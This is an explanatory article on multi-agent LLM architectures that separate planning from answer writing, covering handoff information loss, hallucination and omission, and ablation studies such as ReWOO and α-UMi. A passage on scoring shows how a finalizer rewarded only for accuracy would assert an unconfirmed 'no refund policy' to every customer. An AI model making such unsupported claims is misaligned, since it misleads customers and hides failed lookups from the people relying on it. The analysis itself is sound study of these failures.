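# Multi-agent LLM systems with a separate planner and answer writer: robustness, error propagation and hallucination

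## How the architecture works and what each agent sees

A multi-agent system calls a large language model (LLM) several times with different instructions, so that each call does one part of a larger job. In one design, one agent plans, a second uses tools, a third summarises the results, and a fourth writes the answer from that summary without seeing the raw record. Developers who favour this design expect it to make answers more reliable because each agent has less to read and a narrower task. However, the agent that writes the answer cannot recover information lost in the summary.

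### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A model needs a tool to look up an order or search the web. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a calculator. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the steps. The prompt (the model's input text) describes which tools exist and when each applies. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text with the parameters for the tool. The surrounding program, which holds the function code and the credentials, executes the call and may put the result into a new prompt, which the model uses to write a response.

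Writers disagree about what counts as an "agent". Some require tool use, others planning or some control over the flow of execution. Weber uses a minimal definition, a prompt-and-response component with or without tools, which suits an architecture whose last agent may have no tools. On Weber's account, an agent is defined mainly by its instructions and the model behind them is in principle interchangeable, so four agents can be four prompts to one model.

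The model also has no memory between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes it as a function f(p) → a that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Whatever an agent needs to know about earlier steps must be in its prompt, which can be no longer than the context window. The code around the model, which the textbook calls the harness, builds each prompt, runs the tools and stores the state between calls. An agent "does not see" a tool's output when the harness has left that output out of its prompt.

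The simplest arrangement is a single agent in a loop. In the ReAct pattern (short for "reasoning and acting") the model writes a thought about what to do next, emits an action, usually a tool call, and receives an observation, which is the tool's result. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete and writes its answer. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) gives a more general version in symbols. At step t the system holds an information context I(t), made up of the question, the evidence so far and the history of the interaction. A planning agent reads it and produces a plan π(t), which pairs an intermediate goal with an action. The action yields a piece of evidence e(t), and an aggregation operator D works the new material in:

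I(t+1) = D(I(t), π(t), e(t))

In a short single-agent run, D can simply append each result, so the prompt for the final answer still contains all of them. This stops working on long tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that many tool calls can fill the context window until the model loses track of its original goal or of crucial earlier information. They suggest periodic summaries, a scratchpad for the plan and the main intermediate results, or retrieving only the relevant parts of the history. When D condenses results instead of appending them, something has to decide what to keep, and some multi-agent systems give that decision to a separate agent.

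### Four roles and one refund

The planner decides which steps to take and when to stop. The executor carries out each step, usually by calling a tool. The summarizer condenses the results into a consolidated state, which may be a short text or a set of named fields. The finalizer writes the user's answer from that state. The full trajectory is the complete record of the run, including plans, tool calls, raw outputs and errors. A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

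Suppose a customer of an online shop asks whether she can get a refund on order 4417, and for how much. The planner writes two steps: look up the order, then look up the refund policy that applies to it. The executor queries the order database and gets back 240 dollars. It queries the policy database and gets back nothing, neither a policy nor an error message. The summarizer writes down what there is:

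- order: 4417
- amount: 240
- policy: null

("Null" means the field is empty.) Both steps have run, so the planner stops. The harness gives the finalizer the customer's question and these three lines, and the finalizer has to write a reply.

Different runs could have produced the same three lines. The shop may have no refund policy for this kind of product, the policy database may have been down, or the executor may have searched under the wrong category. Someone reading the log could begin to tell which of these happened, but the finalizer doesn't see the log. An honest reply would be that the order came to 240 dollars and that the system could not find the refund policy. But with the policy field empty, the finalizer could also answer "nothing forbids it, so yes, 240 dollars" or "this order does not qualify". The amount may also be wrong, because 240 dollars is what the order lookup returned,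 and the refund might exclude shipping or a restocking fee.

Published systems use role names loosely. In the planner-caller-summarizer pattern that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a separate module executes the tool and returns a summarized observation to the planner, but the pattern does not specify which agent writes to the user. In Weber's planner-executor pattern, workers report back so that the planner can revise its plan. Weber's closest equivalent to a finalizer is in a different pattern, orchestrator-worker, where another agent may consolidate the partial results. *GraphPlanner* (2026) has a planner, an executor and a summarizer, but the executor can write the final answer, and the summarizer turns long content into a readable passage. To tell whether a system separates planning from answering, one has to check what text the last model call receives.

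### What the finalizer reads

Most designs fall near one of four types, which differ in how much of the refund case would reach the finalizer.

| What the finalizer reads | What it gets for order 4417 | What it can learn about the policy lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The full trajectory | The question, the plan, both tool calls and both raw results | The exact query and the empty reply |
| The question plus the other agents' outputs | The question, the plan and the executor's report on each step | Whatever the executor reported |
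| Only the previous agent's text | A sentence or two from the summarizer | Whatever the summarizer chose to mention |
| Only typed state fields | order: 4417, amount: 240, policy: null | That the field is empty, but not why |

The last two rows show the strict form of the architecture. Many published agents called "summarizers" read the full trajectory and belong in the top row, so results about them may not hold for a finalizer that receives only "policy: null". Strict designs normally also pass the user's question, either in the instructions or as another field.

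The travel planner in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025) is close to the bottom row of the table. Expert agents look up facts on topics such as transport and restaurants, an orchestrator decides which agent acts next, and a plan compiler writes the plan from the user's request and the facts in a structured notebook. The paper gives each agent i an observation function, o_i(w), which selects the parts of the full state w that the agent can see. Each of the table's four rows is a different choice of this function for the finalizer.

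Developers often choose what an agent sees through a software setting, and the defaults differ between frameworks. OpenAI's Agents SDK shows the receiving agent the entire previous conversation at a handoff unless the developer supplies an input filter. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also passes on the message history by default, but without system messages. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes a filter that removes tool calls as well. LangChain's supervisor library can give the supervisor either an agent's full message history or only its last message, and an earlier LangChain reference page gives the last message as the default.

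Typed fields do not guarantee a strict design either. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an agent can save its output under a named key, and a later agent's instructions can include that output by name. But as ADK's *IncludeContents* explains, the later agent also receives the relevant conversation history unless the developer switches that off. The saved output may also be free prose, since ADK saves the agent's final response whether or not it is structured.

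Slack's service for investigating security alerts is nearer the strict end. *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a director agent that keeps a journal, experts that gather evidence, and a critic that produces a scored review and a timeline. Each agent invocation receives no message history from earlier ones beyond the journal, review and timeline. However, the critic has tools to open the raw output behind any finding, which the finalizer in the refund example cannot do.

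### Claimed benefits and matching risks

Developers give several reasons for dividing the work between a planner and an answer writer, but the mechanism behind each expected benefit also creates a risk. These benefits and risks are hypotheses to test.

The most common reason to give agents separate contexts is to keep each context short. OpenAI's guide to its multi-agent mode recommends separate contexts because they reduce interference between unrelated lines of work, and Slack's engineers say that even approaching the window's limit can degrade responses. Context length hardly matters for one refund, but a Slack investigation can take hundreds of model requests and generate megabytes of output, so some condensing is hard to avoid. Condensing can lose facts, because the summarizer has to judge what matters before anyone has written the answer. If the policy lookup had returned a page of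 text with a clause about opened boxes, a summarizer might have written "policy: refundable" and dropped the clause. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes a related problem in coding agents, where a worker that starts with a fresh context has to rediscover evidence its supervisor already had. A finalizer without tools cannot look up facts that the summary left out.

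Specialised roles should help because an agent can do a job better when it has only that job and instructions written for it. ADK's documentation lists specialisation among the advantages of multi-agent systems, along with modularity and easier maintenance. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a design that goes further by using a different fine-tuned model for each of planning, calling and summarising. But every extra role adds a handoff, which can distort the information being passed on. OpenAI's guide recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before. The refund question partly fits that description because the right policy depends on what the customer ordered.

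Less obviously, separating the agents' contexts can also isolate faults. If a tool returns garbage, it can stay in the executor's context and never enter the prompt that produces the answer. Bengre and Curme argue similarly that reviewers should not inherit the supervisor's reasoning in case they anchor on it, and Slack's engineers worry that too much sharing encourages confirmation bias. But the separation can also hide errors the finalizer needs to know about, such as a timeout or an empty reply. The planner can miss these errors too. *Aime* (2025), which proposes a more flexible multi-agent framework, points out that unreliable feedback from executors degrades the performance of the whole system.

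It is hard to say whether these arguments favor giving a finalizer the full conversation. Bengre and Curme recommend passing it to an agent that continues work in progress and withholding it from one that checks work independently. A finalizer does some of both. It needs the evidence to write the answer, but it may do better without the planner's expectations about what the answer will be.

A compact state is also easier to inspect. A developer can read three fields faster than a log, and a few lines of ordinary code could block any reply about refunds while the policy field is empty. Slack's journal sorts its entries into decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, and its timeline lists the most significant gaps in the evidence. But readers may trust a tidy record more than they should. "Amount: 240" has no source or time attached, so they can't tell whether the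 figure came from the database or from a summarizer's guess. Slack's engineers add citations and credibility scores to findings because some may be invented or based on gross misreadings of the data. They concede that a model also produces the scores, and that it is fair to ask whether they give a false sense of assurance.

### Robustness, hallucination and omission

A system is robust if, when a step goes wrong, it still gives a correct answer or tells the user what it could not establish. In the single-agent setup that Van Duijn and colleagues describe, the harness returns the error message as an observation, and the model then corrects the arguments and tries again, switches to another tool, or informs the user. The four-role architecture splits these options between agents. The planner can order a retry, but a separate agent, the finalizer, writes to the user. The finalizer cannot order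 a retry, and it can report a failure only if some trace of the failure has survived the handoffs.

By this definition, "I found your order but could not find the refund policy" is a robust reply, even though it doesn't answer the question. "Yes, 240 dollars" might be right by chance for this customer, so robustness has to be judged over many runs. Those runs should include some where nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a system that always replied that it couldn't find the answer would look perfectly robust.

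Hallucination has two senses. A factuality hallucination is a claim that is false or has no basis in established knowledge. A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that conflicts with the source the model received or with the rest of its own answer. A claim can be one without being the other. Suppose the order database lists 240 dollars but is out of date, and the customer actually paid 204. A finalizer that writes "240" makes only a factuality error, while one that writes "204" by mistake makes only a faithfulness error. Fabrication after a tool failure is a narrower case, such as when the finalizer states a "30-day refund window" that no tool returned.

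In a system with a summarizer, whether an answer is faithful also depends on the source it is compared with. Suppose the summarizer had written "policy: full refund" after the empty lookup. If the finalizer then promised a full refund, its answer would be faithful to the consolidated state but unsupported by the full trajectory. A test that checks answers only against the state would not catch the error.

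Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use "hallucination" far more broadly, to cover fictitious or erroneous operations at any stage of an agent's work, including reasoning, tool use, memory and communication. They stress that such errors can spread and accumulate from step to step. One cause they list is omitting a necessary sub-goal, as when a planner never schedules the policy lookup. That is a planning error, and it becomes a hallucination in the narrower sense only if the answer contains a false or unsupported claim.

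An answer has an omission when it leaves out something relevant that the user needed. For example, "Your order came to 240 dollars" is true and faithful to the state, but it doesn't mention that the policy lookup returned nothing, so the customer may well take it for a yes. A system can lower its hallucination count just by leaving more out, because shorter and vaguer answers contain fewer claims that could be false.

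## What theory says about answering from a summary

Information theory limits how well a finalizer can do when it reads only the consolidated state, however good the model is. But this limit is relative to an ideal reader of the full record, and real models read long records imperfectly. Theorists reach different conclusions about multi-agent systems largely because they treat this imperfection differently.

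### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the argument with three symbols. Y is the correct answer. C is the full context, which for the refund system means the user's question and the full trajectory. M is the message that one agent passes to the next, such as the consolidated state. The summarizer writes M from C, so M = g(C), where g may include some randomness because a model samples its words. Anyone who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M. Under that condition a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applies:

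I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much reading the context C reduces uncertainty about the answer Y. Rewriting a record can preserve or lose information about the answer, but cannot add any.

Having more information does not always mean making fewer errors, so Tran and Kiela prove a separate result about errors. They define P_e(X) as the lowest error probability that any decision rule could reach if it saw only X. Now take any rule for answering from M. Someone who has C can imitate it by first writing the summary that the summarizer would have written and then applying the same rule to that summary. The imitation errs exactly as often as the original. A reader of C therefore has every option open to a reader of M, and possibly better ones:

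P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

In the refund example, the finalizer received the line "policy: null". Suppose that 80% of the time, "null" means the shop has no refund policy for the product, and the other 20% of the time it means the lookup failed. The reply has to tell the customer which is true, and nothing else in the state distinguishes the two cases. The finalizer does best by always replying that no policy exists, which is wrong 20% of the time. If it chose between the two answers at random in the same 80:20 proportion, it would be wrong 32% of the time. A better model or prompt can't lower the error rate below 20%, because the input is the same in both cases.

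A reader of the full record can avoid errors entirely if the log differs between the two cases. If the log also looks the same in both, that reader faces the same 20% error rate, and the developer has to fix the tool.

The inequality allows a short summary to be as useful as the full log, because the two sides are equal when M keeps everything in C that bears on the answer. For example, three lines would be enough to match the log if the summarizer wrote "policy: none exists" in one case and "policy: lookup failed" in the other.

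The argument has two important premises. The first, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", is that the reader of C extracts everything useful from it, however long it is. P_e(C) describes the best possible rule, which a real model may not find. The second is that the reader can do whatever computation is needed to recreate the summary from C.

The other premise is that no new information reaches the other agents. If the summarizer could consult a second policy database, M would contain something absent from C, and the inequality would no longer apply. For a fair comparison, the single reader would then need that database's reply too.

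Tran and Kiela also relax the assumption that the reader uses its context perfectly. They model an imperfect reader as one working from a degraded context, with parts masked, altered or buried among distractions. The inequality still ranks the intact context above the summary, but it doesn't determine whether the degraded context is better or worse than the summary. A multi-agent system can therefore do better if the single agent loses more information by reading badly than the summary leaves out. In their experiments on multi-step questions, the single agent usually matched or beat multi-agent systems given the same budget of reasoning tokens.

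### Networks of agents and the last message

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the argument to whole networks. In their model, each agent receives messages from earlier agents and may also receive an outside signal of its own, such as a tool result. The last agent chooses the action. They prove that this network cannot do better than one central decision maker who has all the same signals and uses them optimally.

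This result still holds when agents call tools. The executor's two database replies bring new information into the refund system, but the central decision maker receives them too. The result also applies to reviewers. A critic that rereads "policy: null" adds no information, though repeating the lookup might.

For a finalizer, the relevant quantity is the information available at the last step. Ao and colleagues put everything the last agent can see into a single object M, and the best decision based on M limits the whole system. They also calculate the price of the missing information. Under logarithmic loss, a score that penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability it gave to the true outcome, the price is

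I(Y;H|M)

where H is the information available before communication. The expression stands for what H reveals about the answer beyond what M reveals. In the refund example it comes to 0.72 bits, the uncertainty in an 80:20 gamble that the log would have resolved. Along a chain of handoffs the losses add up, so a careful summarizer cannot restore what the executor's report dropped.

The model also allows a case to be passed to a human. Ao and colleagues show that the best policy is to do so whenever the expected loss from the best automatic answer exceeds the loss from review. If a wrong refund reply costs the shop 10 dollars, a 20% error rate means an expected loss of 2 dollars per reply, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. One can treat the reply "I could not find the refund policy" the same way, as an option with its own expected loss. But to apply the rule, the finalizer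 needs the fraction of "null" results that are due to a failure, which is 20% here. The state doesn't contain that figure, so a developer would have to estimate it from logs and supply it.

Ao and colleagues illustrated the theory with 200 four-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the question itself. They also tested relays of agents, in which the first agent wrote an analysis without answering and each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, where guessing would give 25%. This setup is harsher than most planner-finalizer systems because the last agent never saw the question.

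The format of the message also mattered. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay reached 58.1% when the agents passed prose and 75.2% when they passed a probability for each choice. However, the last agent in the probability relay only had to pick the largest number, and probabilities can be a poor message for an agent that has to write a reply from evidence.

### Accurate reports that lose the answer

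*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example of such a failure. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. Both types are equally likely, so whatever each agent has seen, it can honestly report only a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Both reports are accurate, but even together they don't help determine whether the delivery matches. The agents could settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

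They tested a larger version in which agents compared orders with products on connector, capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities with a Bayesian formula gave 44 correct predictions out of 60. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a final model instead, the model got all 60 right. A consolidated state that stores a confidence score for each finding could have the same weakness, because the finalizer may need to combine the findings rather than their scores.

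Chu and Shen also tested whether the theory predicts the size of the loss. They built tasks for which they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly, and varied how much information the probability reports discarded. With Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the measured penalty differed from the calculated loss by at most 0.020 nats across nine settings. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The tasks were small and synthetic, and nobody can calculate the ideal prediction this way for an ordinary customer question.

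A message format that can carry the answer doesn't help if the sender picks the wrong facts. In another task, one agent had a table of service decisions and a second agent had the query, which specified one entry. A sender without the query has to send roughly the whole table. If the second agent first requests one of 64 entries, the request takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With messages limited to 64 tokens, requesting the entry first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, against 74 when the table holder sent as many entries as fitted. The gap disappeared when both agents had the query from the start, and also when a compact code let the whole table fit in one message. A summarizer that isn't given the user's question is in the same position as the table holder, which is a good reason to include the question in its input.

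A finalizer can also give a wrong answer when the state it reads contains the right one. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, and it answered 22 of 25 queries correctly. When they raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

A single agent that reads the full trajectory is even more exposed to this problem because its input keeps growing. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the drawbacks of a long input against those of a summary.

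A task in their model is a chain of L steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability ε(c) when the agent has c tokens in its context. Anchan and Sen work with the logarithm

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

so that they can add up steps instead of multiplying probabilities. The single agent starts with c₀ tokens of instructions and gains k tokens per step, so at step t it reads c₀ + kt tokens. In the decomposed system, an agent hands over to a fresh one that starts from the instructions and a summary of s tokens. Both systems get the same reasoning budget per step.

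The attention tax at step t is the extra log-loss that the single agent pays for its longer context, compared with a fresh agent on its first step:

a(t) = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The handoff tax, h, is the extra log-loss caused by starting from a summary, after accounting for context length. Anchan and Sen measure it by running the same stretch of work twice, from the full record and from the summary. The raw difference in log-loss understates the tax because the agent with the summary also benefits from a shorter context, so they measure that benefit separately and add it back.

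Their crossover theorem covers a system that hands over after every step. It assumes that failures never become rarer as the context grows, so the attention tax a(t) can only rise or stay level. If it eventually exceeds the handoff tax h, the decomposed system wins at every depth from some threshold L* onward. Otherwise, this kind of decomposition never wins. Each additional step changes the decomposed system's advantage by a(t) − h. These changes never decrease, so once the advantage turns positive, it stays positive.

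If accuracy does not depend on context length, the attention tax is zero and a handoff can only reduce accuracy. A single agent then does at least as well at any depth, as Tran and Kiela conclude. If accuracy does fall as context grows, agents that each handle several steps can beat a single agent even where handing over after every step never would. They incur the handoff tax once and avoid the attention tax on many steps.

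Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and a handoff tax of 0.02. When g is a straight line with slope λ, the decomposed system wins if

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

so it first wins at 22 transactions. For long ledgers, the best number of transactions per agent is √(2h / (λk)) = √20, or about 4.5.

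The figure of 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every transaction. The same formulas give these chances of reconciling the whole ledger without an error:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every transaction | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, decomposition already does much better at 20 transactions. The refund question has only two steps, and with these numbers a handoff between them would not be worthwhile. Anchan and Sen chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them.

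### The ledger test

They then ran a real version of the task with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each transaction came with about 400 tokens of text, and some referred to an earlier transaction only by its identifier. The single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the decomposed system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

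The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. The handoff tax was harder to estimate. On a separate set of ledgers, agents that continued from the full history failed on 5.2% of the steps that counted, compared with 2.0% for agents that started from a note. After adjusting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated the tax at 0.036 nats per handoff, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with no tax or with one five times the estimate.

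They predicted from these two measurements that decomposition would start to do better at a depth of 10 transactions (uncertainty range 6 to 27). They compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three depths. A system succeeded on a ledger if it got every step right, apart from percentage fees, and carried the balance correctly through every note. They excluded these fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

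| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five per agent, predicted | Five per agent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The decomposed system outperformed the single agent at all three depths, and every observed rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. But Anchan and Sen ran nothing at or below the predicted crossing point, so they did not test whether the single agent wins on short ledgers. They also settled the details of the analysis after the runs. Counting the notes, the decomposed system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions and about the same number at 100.

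The result applies only partly to a finalizer, because the notes went to another worker doing the same job, and the experimenters, unlike most summarizers, knew in advance which facts the reader would need.

An earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen is closer to the finalizer's job in one respect. They gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses missing a required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the top of the prompt, far from the question. A finalizer given a long trajectory might likewise get the refund amount right but leave out the failed lookups it was instructed to mention.

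### Why other theorems reach different conclusions

In *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their model, the advantage of a multi-agent system over a single agent grows without limit as the task gets longer. This looks like the opposite of the data processing argument.

A task in this model has d steps, its depth, and each step demands w different capabilities, its width. If an agent succeeds at each capability with probability q, it gets a step right with probability s = q^w and the whole task right with probability s^d. In the multi-agent system, N agents answer each step independently. If at least one of them is right, an aggregator picks a correct answer with probability r. The proofs give this system a success rate of

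[r(1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d

although the printed definition puts r outside the power. Take s = 0.9, three agents and r = 0.95. Over 10 steps the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the multi-agent system 59%. Over 50 steps both do badly, at 0.5% and 7%, but the ratio between them has grown from under 2 to about 14. As width grows, by contrast, the relative gain levels off at (rN)^d − 1.

The theorem covers only cases where the multi-agent system is ahead on each step. With r = 0.85 in the same example, the system would be behind, and would fall further behind as the task got longer.

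This does not contradict Tran and Kiela, because Tang and colleagues let the multi-agent system make N attempts at every step without counting the computation they use. They also assume that the agents' errors are independent and that handoffs lose no information. As Anchan and Sen point out, the gain comes from repeated attempts, and the theorem has little bearing on whether to divide a task. It describes debate, where an aggregator compares several complete answers, whereas a finalizer in the strict design has only one state to read. A developer could still repeat steps earlier in the system, for example by having three executors look up the refund policy. That helps only if the executors fail independently, which they would not if they all queried a database that was down.

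*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) also describes limits on what short messages can achieve, based on a worst-case analysis of Transformers, the type of neural network behind current LLMs. If agents can solve a task with a fixed amount of communication, however long the input, then a single agent can solve it in a fixed number of reasoning steps. Dividing the work can shorten the chain of reasoning substantially on some tasks, but only if the agents communicate more as the input grows.

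Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, study a design much closer to the one with a finalizer. A planner splits a long document into chunks, workers process one chunk each, and a manager writes the result from the workers' outputs. They compare the system's score with the ideal score and split the logarithm of the shortfall into three parts:

L_sys = L_task + L_agg + L_model

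Task noise, L_task, is the loss caused by information that the output format cannot hold. It remains even when every worker fills in the format perfectly and an ideal manager combines the results. Aggregator noise, L_agg, is the further loss when the real manager combines those perfect outputs. Model noise, L_model, comes from the workers' mistakes, which become more common as chunks get longer.

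The refund system can fail in all three ways. Task noise occurs if "null" stands for two different situations. Model noise occurs if the summarizer writes "policy: full refund" after an empty reply. Aggregator noise occurs if the finalizer treats "null" as permission to refund. A better finalizer can reduce only aggregator noise, which a developer can measure by giving the finalizer correct states written by hand and checking its answers.

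Task noise depends on the instructions as well as the subject. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list split into chunks. The planner tells each worker to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, which is always enough to find the answer. If each worker returned only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the answer would be lost whenever the two smallest numbers overall were in different chunks.

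Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting the input outperforms a single reading beyond some input length, if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. They tested this on six tasks with 128,000-token inputs, using models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. Splitting did about as well as the best single reading, or better, on every task except identifying a masked speaker in a script, where the clues were scattered across chunks. The length at which splitting starts to help may differ for newer models, but the three-way division of errors does not depend on the model.

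The theories differ mainly in what they assume about long contexts, handoffs and computing cost:

| Theory | Does a long context hurt accuracy? | Do handoffs lose information? | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Not in the main proof | Yes, unless the message is complete | Equal reasoning budget | One reader of everything does at least as well |
| Ao and colleagues | No | Yes, unless the message is complete | No limit on the central decision maker | A network cannot beat the central decision maker |
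| Tang and colleagues | No | No | N agents against one | The multi-agent gain grows with depth |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, faster than in proportion to length | Yes, as task noise | Not matched | Splitting wins on long enough inputs |
| Anchan and Sen | Yes, along a curve to be measured | Yes, as the handoff tax | Equal reasoning budget per step | Depends on which tax is larger |

### What a developer still has to measure

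A finalizer usually makes a single call, which simplifies the comparison between the two taxes. Answering from the state is the better choice when

g(full record) − g(state) > h

With the slope and handoff tax from Anchan and Sen's illustration, answering from the state is more accurate once the full record is more than 4,000 tokens longer than the state. But a handoff tax of 0.02 assumes a good summary. A finalizer given the ambiguous "null" is wrong at least 20% of the time. On the same illustrative curve, a model reading the full record would not be wrong that often until the record passed about 44,000 tokens. One badly chosen field can therefore outweigh the benefit of a much shorter context.

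If two situations need different answers but produce the same state, a finalizer that sees only that state can't tell them apart. Changing its model or prompt, or adding another reviewer of the same state, won't help. The developer has to change what the summarizer records, add another lookup, or let the finalizer open the raw record, as the critic in Slack's system can.

How much this matters in practice depends on three rates that no theorem provides: how often real summaries merge cases that need different answers, how often a finalizer misreads a complete state, and how often a finalizer makes errors when it reads full trajectories of realistic length instead.

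They also have to observe what the finalizer writes when the state does not determine the answer. A score that counts only right and wrong answers rewards guessing. Under that score, the best response to "null" is always "this product has no refund policy", even though no tool has confirmed it and it is false for one customer in five. A finalizer can therefore reach the lowest possible error rate while making unsupported claims to every customer whose policy field is empty. "I could not find the policy" becomes the better reply only if the score gives it some credit.

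## Ablation tests of systems with separate planners and answer writers

In an ablation test, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the results change. The most useful test for these systems would keep the planner and the tool results fixed and vary only what the answer writer reads. Developers have rarely run it. Most have compared whole systems or removed the division of labour all at once, and in several of their systems the answer writer still reads the full trajectory.

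### ReWOO and the plan written in advance

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) separated planning from answering mainly to save money. A ReAct agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", avoids this by having the planner write the complete plan before any tool runs. Each step has a label for the evidence it will produce, such as #E1, and later steps can refer to that label before the evidence exists. A worker runs the tools and fills in the labels. The solver, which is ReWOO's finalizer, reads the question, the whole plan and all the evidence in one call.

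For the refund question, the plan might be to look up order 4417, store the result as #E1, and then look up the policy for the product in #E1. If the first lookup returns nothing, the worker still runs the second because the planner has already finished, but the solver sees both empty results.

With OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct across six public benchmarks and was more accurate on all six. The individual scores give an average gain of 2.6 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 4.4. Tools did not always help. On TriviaQA, the model answered 80.6% of questions correctly without tools, compared with 66.6% for ReWOO and 59.4% for ReAct.

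In the tool-failure test, the questions came from HotpotQA, where answers depend on several facts, and every tool returned the text "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct's ordinary failures suggest why its accuracy fell so far. When one tool failed, ReAct often tried a second, and when that failed too, it returned to the first, until it ran out of context. ReWOO can't get into this loop because its planner never receives the tools' results.

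Xu, Peng and colleagues call ReWOO relatively robust on this evidence, but the solver had no tool output to work from, so it must have taken the correct answers behind the 13.2% from the model's memory or guessed them. The test scored only accuracy, so it counted "I could not find this" as wrong, just like an invented answer. Later experiments on failed tools count the two separately.

The same paper gives an early sign that a separate answer writer can introduce errors. Xu, Peng and colleagues examined 100 failures of each system on HotpotQA under normal conditions. In 11 of ReWOO's failures, the plan and evidence were right but the final answer was wrong, compared with 3 of ReAct's. Both systems failed on nearly 60% of the questions, so these errors affected about 6% of all questions for ReWOO and 2% for ReAct. Faulty reasoning accounted for 51 of ReWOO's failures and 76 of ReAct's, which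 helps to explain why ReWOO did slightly better overall.

The planner also made assumptions that no later step corrected. In one type of failure, it planned to fetch a person's Wikipedia entry and have a model extract the person's age. The plan went ahead even when the text contained no age.

### α-UMi and the effect of training

ReWOO used one general-purpose model for its planner and solver. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, instead trained a separate copy of a small model for each role. Their system, α-UMi, has a planner, a caller and a summarizer. Leaving out the fixed instructions that each one also receives, they work as follows:

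r(t) = M_plan(q, τ(t−1))

a(t) = M_call(q, τ(t−1), r(t))

answer = M_sum(q, τ(n−1), r(n))

Here q is the user's request, and τ(t−1) is the record of all earlier reasoning, tool calls and tool results. At step t the planner writes a rationale r(t) and decides whether to use a tool, finish or give up. If it decides to use a tool, the caller writes the tool call a(t). At the last step, n, the summarizer writes the answer.

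The third equation includes τ(n−1), so α-UMi's "summarizer" writes the final answer with the full trajectory as input. α-UMi therefore tests specialised roles, but not the effect of giving the answer writer only a condensed state.

Shen and colleagues compared four ways of training Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. They used ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that require calls to web services through their programming interfaces (APIs). They compared each step with a reference run instead of calling the real services. These are the results for tools that the models had seen in training:

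| Version | Invented API names | Tool choice matches the reference | Overlap with the reference answer (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the whole task | 2.32% | 53.3% | 42.7 |
| One model trained to play all three roles | 2.96% | 51.8% | 27.4 |
| Three models, each trained only for its own role | 7.71% | 45.1% | 41.0 |
| Three models, trained on the whole task and then for their roles (α-UMi) | 0.57% | 58.9% | 43.2 |

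The three models trained separately from the start invented more than three times as many names as the single model, so division alone did not reduce invented names. α-UMi has the same three roles and its agents read the same kinds of input, but its models first learned the whole task together. Shen and colleagues think this gave them an understanding of the task that role training alone does not.

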